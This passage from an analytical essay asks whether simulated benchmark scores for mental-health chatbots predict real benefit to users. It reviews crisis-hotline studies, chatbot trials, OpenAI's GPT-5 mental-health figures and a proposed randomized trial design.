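A later project monitored 2,611 calls to 14 American crisis centres. *Comparing Models of Helper Behavior to Actual Practice in Telephone Crisis Intervention* (2007) reports that the nature and quality of the help varied greatly between centres. In 1,431 crisis calls from this project, empathy and respect were associated with better outcomes for callers, as was a supportive approach with good contact and collaborative problem solving, but active listening was not.

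The last result may differ from the others because a volunteer can paraphrase everything a caller says and still sound bored. That result and Elliott's finding about reflections suggest that a judge's overall impression of empathy may predict benefit better than a count of listening techniques. This makes tests harder to design, because judges agree more easily on the techniques.

*National Suicide Prevention Lifeline Now 988 Suicide and Crisis Lifeline* (Gould, 2025) reports interviews with 437 suicidal people who had called the American crisis line. Nearly 98% thought the call had helped, and 88.1% said it had stopped them from killing themselves. Callers were much more likely to consider the call effective if they felt a connection with the counsellor, worked on problems together or discussed how to stay safe. But each caller rated both the counsellor and the result, so general gratitude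 could have raised both ratings. People who found the call useless may also have been less willing to be interviewed.

Following up with callers is difficult. *An evaluation of crisis hotline outcomes. Part 1* (2007) covers 1,617 people in crisis who weren't suicidal, and *An evaluation of crisis hotline outcomes. Part 2* (2007) covers 1,085 who were. Both groups improved during the call and over the next few weeks, but people tend to call at their worst moments, so some would have felt better anyway. Only 49.5% of the first group and 35.0% of the second took part in the follow-up. Suppose 60% of the suicidal callers who took part had improved. The share among all 1,085 could then be anywhere from 21%, if nobody else improved, to 86%, if everybody else did.

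### Trials with real users

Few studies of language models in mental health care have measured outcomes. *It's Not Only Attention We Need*, a 2025 review, covered 55 papers, of which only four assessed effects on treatment or its results, and only two of those four included diagnosed patients.

The best-known trial tested Therabot, a chatbot from Dartmouth. In *Randomized trial of a generative AI chatbot for mental health treatment*, Heinz, Mackin and Trudeau randomly assigned 210 adults with depression, anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder to Therabot or a waiting list. Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025) reports that depressive symptoms fell by an average of 51% among participants with depression who used the chatbot. This figure includes any improvement that would have happened without Therabot, so the comparison with the waiting list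 is a better measure of its effect. Because the trial tested only one chatbot, it can't show whether a chatbot with a higher test score would have helped more.

*The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots*, a meta-analysis from November 2026, found that the chatbots reduced depression by 0.40 standard deviations compared with control groups (95% interval 0.17 to 0.62) across ten studies with 1,301 participants. With an effect of that size, a randomly chosen chatbot user would be less depressed than a randomly chosen control participant about 61% of the time. Across eight studies of anxiety, the difference was only 0.03 standard deviations and could easily be zero. A single win rate may therefore predict one kind of benefit but not another.

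A trial must include at least two systems to provide evidence about a ranking. Kuta, Novak and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot*, randomly assigned 185 adults to a therapy chatbot, ChatGPT or assessment alone. This is close to the right design, but with about 60 people in each group, the trial could reliably detect only differences of about half a standard deviation or more. A test would also have a 50% chance of predicting the better of the two systems by luck.

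Other recent studies have used either simulated or real users. In *Large Language Model–Based Behavioral Activation Chatbot for Young People With Depression*, Kuhlmeier, Hanschmann and colleagues (2026) evaluated their chatbot with artificial users and clinical experts. In *User Experience and Early Clinical Outcomes of a Mental Wellness Chatbot*, Graupensperger, Ward and colleagues (2026) studied the experience and early symptom changes of 125 people who used a prototype for two weeks. Most of the second team work at Spring Health, which built VERA-MH, so one organisation already has both a simulated test and experience of measuring outcomes. But none of these trials and pilots was designed to test whether systems that score higher in simulation help people more.

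### Scoring live sessions

Judges can also score a chatbot's conversations with real people, which avoids the problems of simulation but doesn't show whether the skills they reward are helpful. In *Exploring the therapeutic competencies of large language models*, Arthur Herbener and colleagues gave 65 young adults with mild to moderate distress one session of cognitive behavioural therapy with a chatbot. Trained graduate students scored the transcripts on the Cognitive Therapy Scale, which other researchers had used to assess human therapists (Dolan, 2026, *Study finds AI chatbots can conduct basic therapy sessions*).

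The chatbot reached the usual threshold for competence, 40 points out of 66, in 30 of the 65 sessions. Its adjusted average was 38.1, compared with 40.3 for human therapists in earlier studies. The size and direction of the difference depended heavily on which therapists the chatbot was compared with. It scored 0.30 standard deviations below therapists across all the human studies, 0.08 below those in the six high-quality studies (not a significant difference), and 0.52 above those in five medium-quality studies.

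The chatbot did better than human therapists on general skills, including communicating empathy. It did worse on techniques specific to the therapy, such as identifying the beliefs behind a problem and adapting the treatment to the person. A test of expressed empathy would have missed this weakness. The raters knew they were scoring an AI and had to score text using a scale designed for audio and video recordings. Herbener also cautions that observable skill is not the same as clinical effectiveness.

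Limbic, which sells AI for mental health care, has published clinicians' preferences and users' recovery rates in the same study. According to Limbic's *A Cognitive Layer Architecture to Support Large-Language Model Performance in Psychotherapy Interactions*, 227 participants had live sessions with a general language model, the same model with Limbic's added software, or a licensed human therapist. Twenty-two clinicians then rated the transcripts without knowing which was which. According to the company's press release on Business Wire, the clinicians preferred the agents with Limbic's software 82.7% of the time.

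The recovery rates come from a separate analysis of 8,920 people who used Limbic's services. Of those with the most exposure to the software, 51.7% recovered, compared with 32.8% of those with less. But exposure wasn't randomly assigned, and motivated people may both use an app more and recover more often. Suppose 60% of motivated users and 25% of the rest recover, whatever software they use. If 76% of the high-exposure group and 22% of the low-exposure group are motivated, their recovery rates will be about 52% and 33%, so motivation alone could produce the whole gap. The analysis also didn't compare recovery after sessions that clinicians would rate highly with recovery after those they would rate poorly.

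### OpenAI's estimates from real traffic

A company with millions of users can check whether a model that improves on tests also behaves better in ordinary use. In October 2025, OpenAI published test scores and figures from ordinary use for an update to GPT-5, the model behind ChatGPT at the time.

| Measure | Psychosis, mania and related problems | Self-harm and suicide | Emotional reliance on AI |
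|---|---|---|---|
| Real traffic: estimated share of weekly users with signs of the problem | 0.07% | 0.15% | 0.15% |
| Real traffic: estimated fall in undesired replies since the previous GPT-5 | 65% | 65% | about 80% |
| Hard cases rated by clinicians: fall in undesired replies compared with GPT-4o | 39% | 52% | 42% |
| Hard cases graded automatically: acceptable replies, previous → updated GPT-5 | 27% → 92% | 77% → 91% | 50% → 97% |

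The automated tests and the estimates from real traffic both show an improvement from the update, but they differ on its size. Unacceptable replies about psychosis and related problems fell by 89% on the tests, from 73% to 8%, and by 65% in real traffic. For emotional reliance, the drop was 94% on the tests and about 80% in traffic. The drops for suicide were much closer, at 61% on the tests and 65% in traffic, although the traffic estimate also reflects extra safeguards that OpenAI introduced alongside the new model.

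The way OpenAI chose the test cases probably explains part of the difference. According to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the company built the tests around cases that its existing models weren't yet handling well. The older model was therefore bound to score badly, and almost any different model would have looked better. The clinicians' ratings can't establish the size of the improvement, because they compare the update with GPT-4o, an earlier model.

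Estimates from real traffic are also hard to make accurately, because the relevant messages are rare. OpenAI estimates that 0.05% of messages, or 500 in every million, contain signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. A detector that found 400 of these and wrongly flagged 0.1% of the other messages would produce about 1,000 false alarms, so roughly 70% of its flags would be wrong. OpenAI acknowledges this difficulty and warns that small changes in its methods can change the numbers a lot. Even perfect estimates would measure only how often replies followed OpenAI's guidelines, because the company did not report what happened to the people who read the replies.

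### A study that would close the gap

Researchers could test whether a win rate predicts benefit by ranking several systems in simulation, randomly assigning real people to use the same systems, and checking whether the higher-ranked systems help people more.

1. Choose systems with clearly different win rates that have all passed a basic safety review. Keep each version unchanged and publish the ranking before the trial begins.
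2. Recruit consenting adults with mild or moderate distress. Randomly assign each to one of the systems, or to a group that only fills in questionnaires.
3. After each conversation, ask the person how supported they felt. Have judges who don't know the win rates assess the transcripts.
4. Measure distress again several weeks later, including among people who stopped using the system.
5. Compare the order of the systems in simulation with their order on judged quality, felt support and later distress.

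The separate measures would show where a prediction failed. If judges ranked the systems the same way in conversations with real people as in simulated ones, but users felt best supported by a system other than the judges' top choice, improving the simulator wouldn't solve the problem.

The trial needs more than two or three systems. A useless test has a 1 in 6 chance of putting three systems in the right order, but only a 1 in 24 chance with four and 1 in 720 with six. With six systems, even a ranking that swapped two close neighbours would be unlikely to arise by chance.

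It also needs many people per system, because random differences between groups can make a good test look bad. Even if the simulated scores matched the systems' true effects perfectly, their expected correlation with the measured effects would be only about

√(V / (V + 1/n))

where V is the variance of the true effects, measured in standard deviations of the outcome, and n is the number of people per system. Suppose the true effects have a standard deviation of 0.1, so that V is 0.01. With 50 people per system, a perfect test would show a correlation of about 0.58. With 400, it would show about 0.89. Six systems would then require 2,400 people, plus the comparison group and extra recruits to make up for those who drop out.

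A trial result showing that test scores predict effects on real people would apply to the systems and people in that trial. If developers trained new models to score well with the same simulator, those models could win more comparisons without helping people more, so researchers would need to check the ranking again.

People in acute crisis shouldn't take part in a trial like this. It would be wrong to assign a suicidal person to questionnaires alone, or to a system that researchers expect to do worse, and someone in that state may not be able to give meaningful consent. Researchers could compare two systems that clinicians consider equally safe, alongside ordinary care and with a trained person ready to take over. But the more often that person stepped in, the less the trial would show about the systems.

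Suicide attempts are also too rare to serve as the main outcome of most trials. Mishara and Daigle knew of three attempts after the 617 calls they studied, or about 0.5%. A trial would need about 9,600 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 0.5% to 0.25%. Researchers would have to rely on more immediate results, such as whether a person who has pills at hand agrees to put them out of reach and later confirms doing so.
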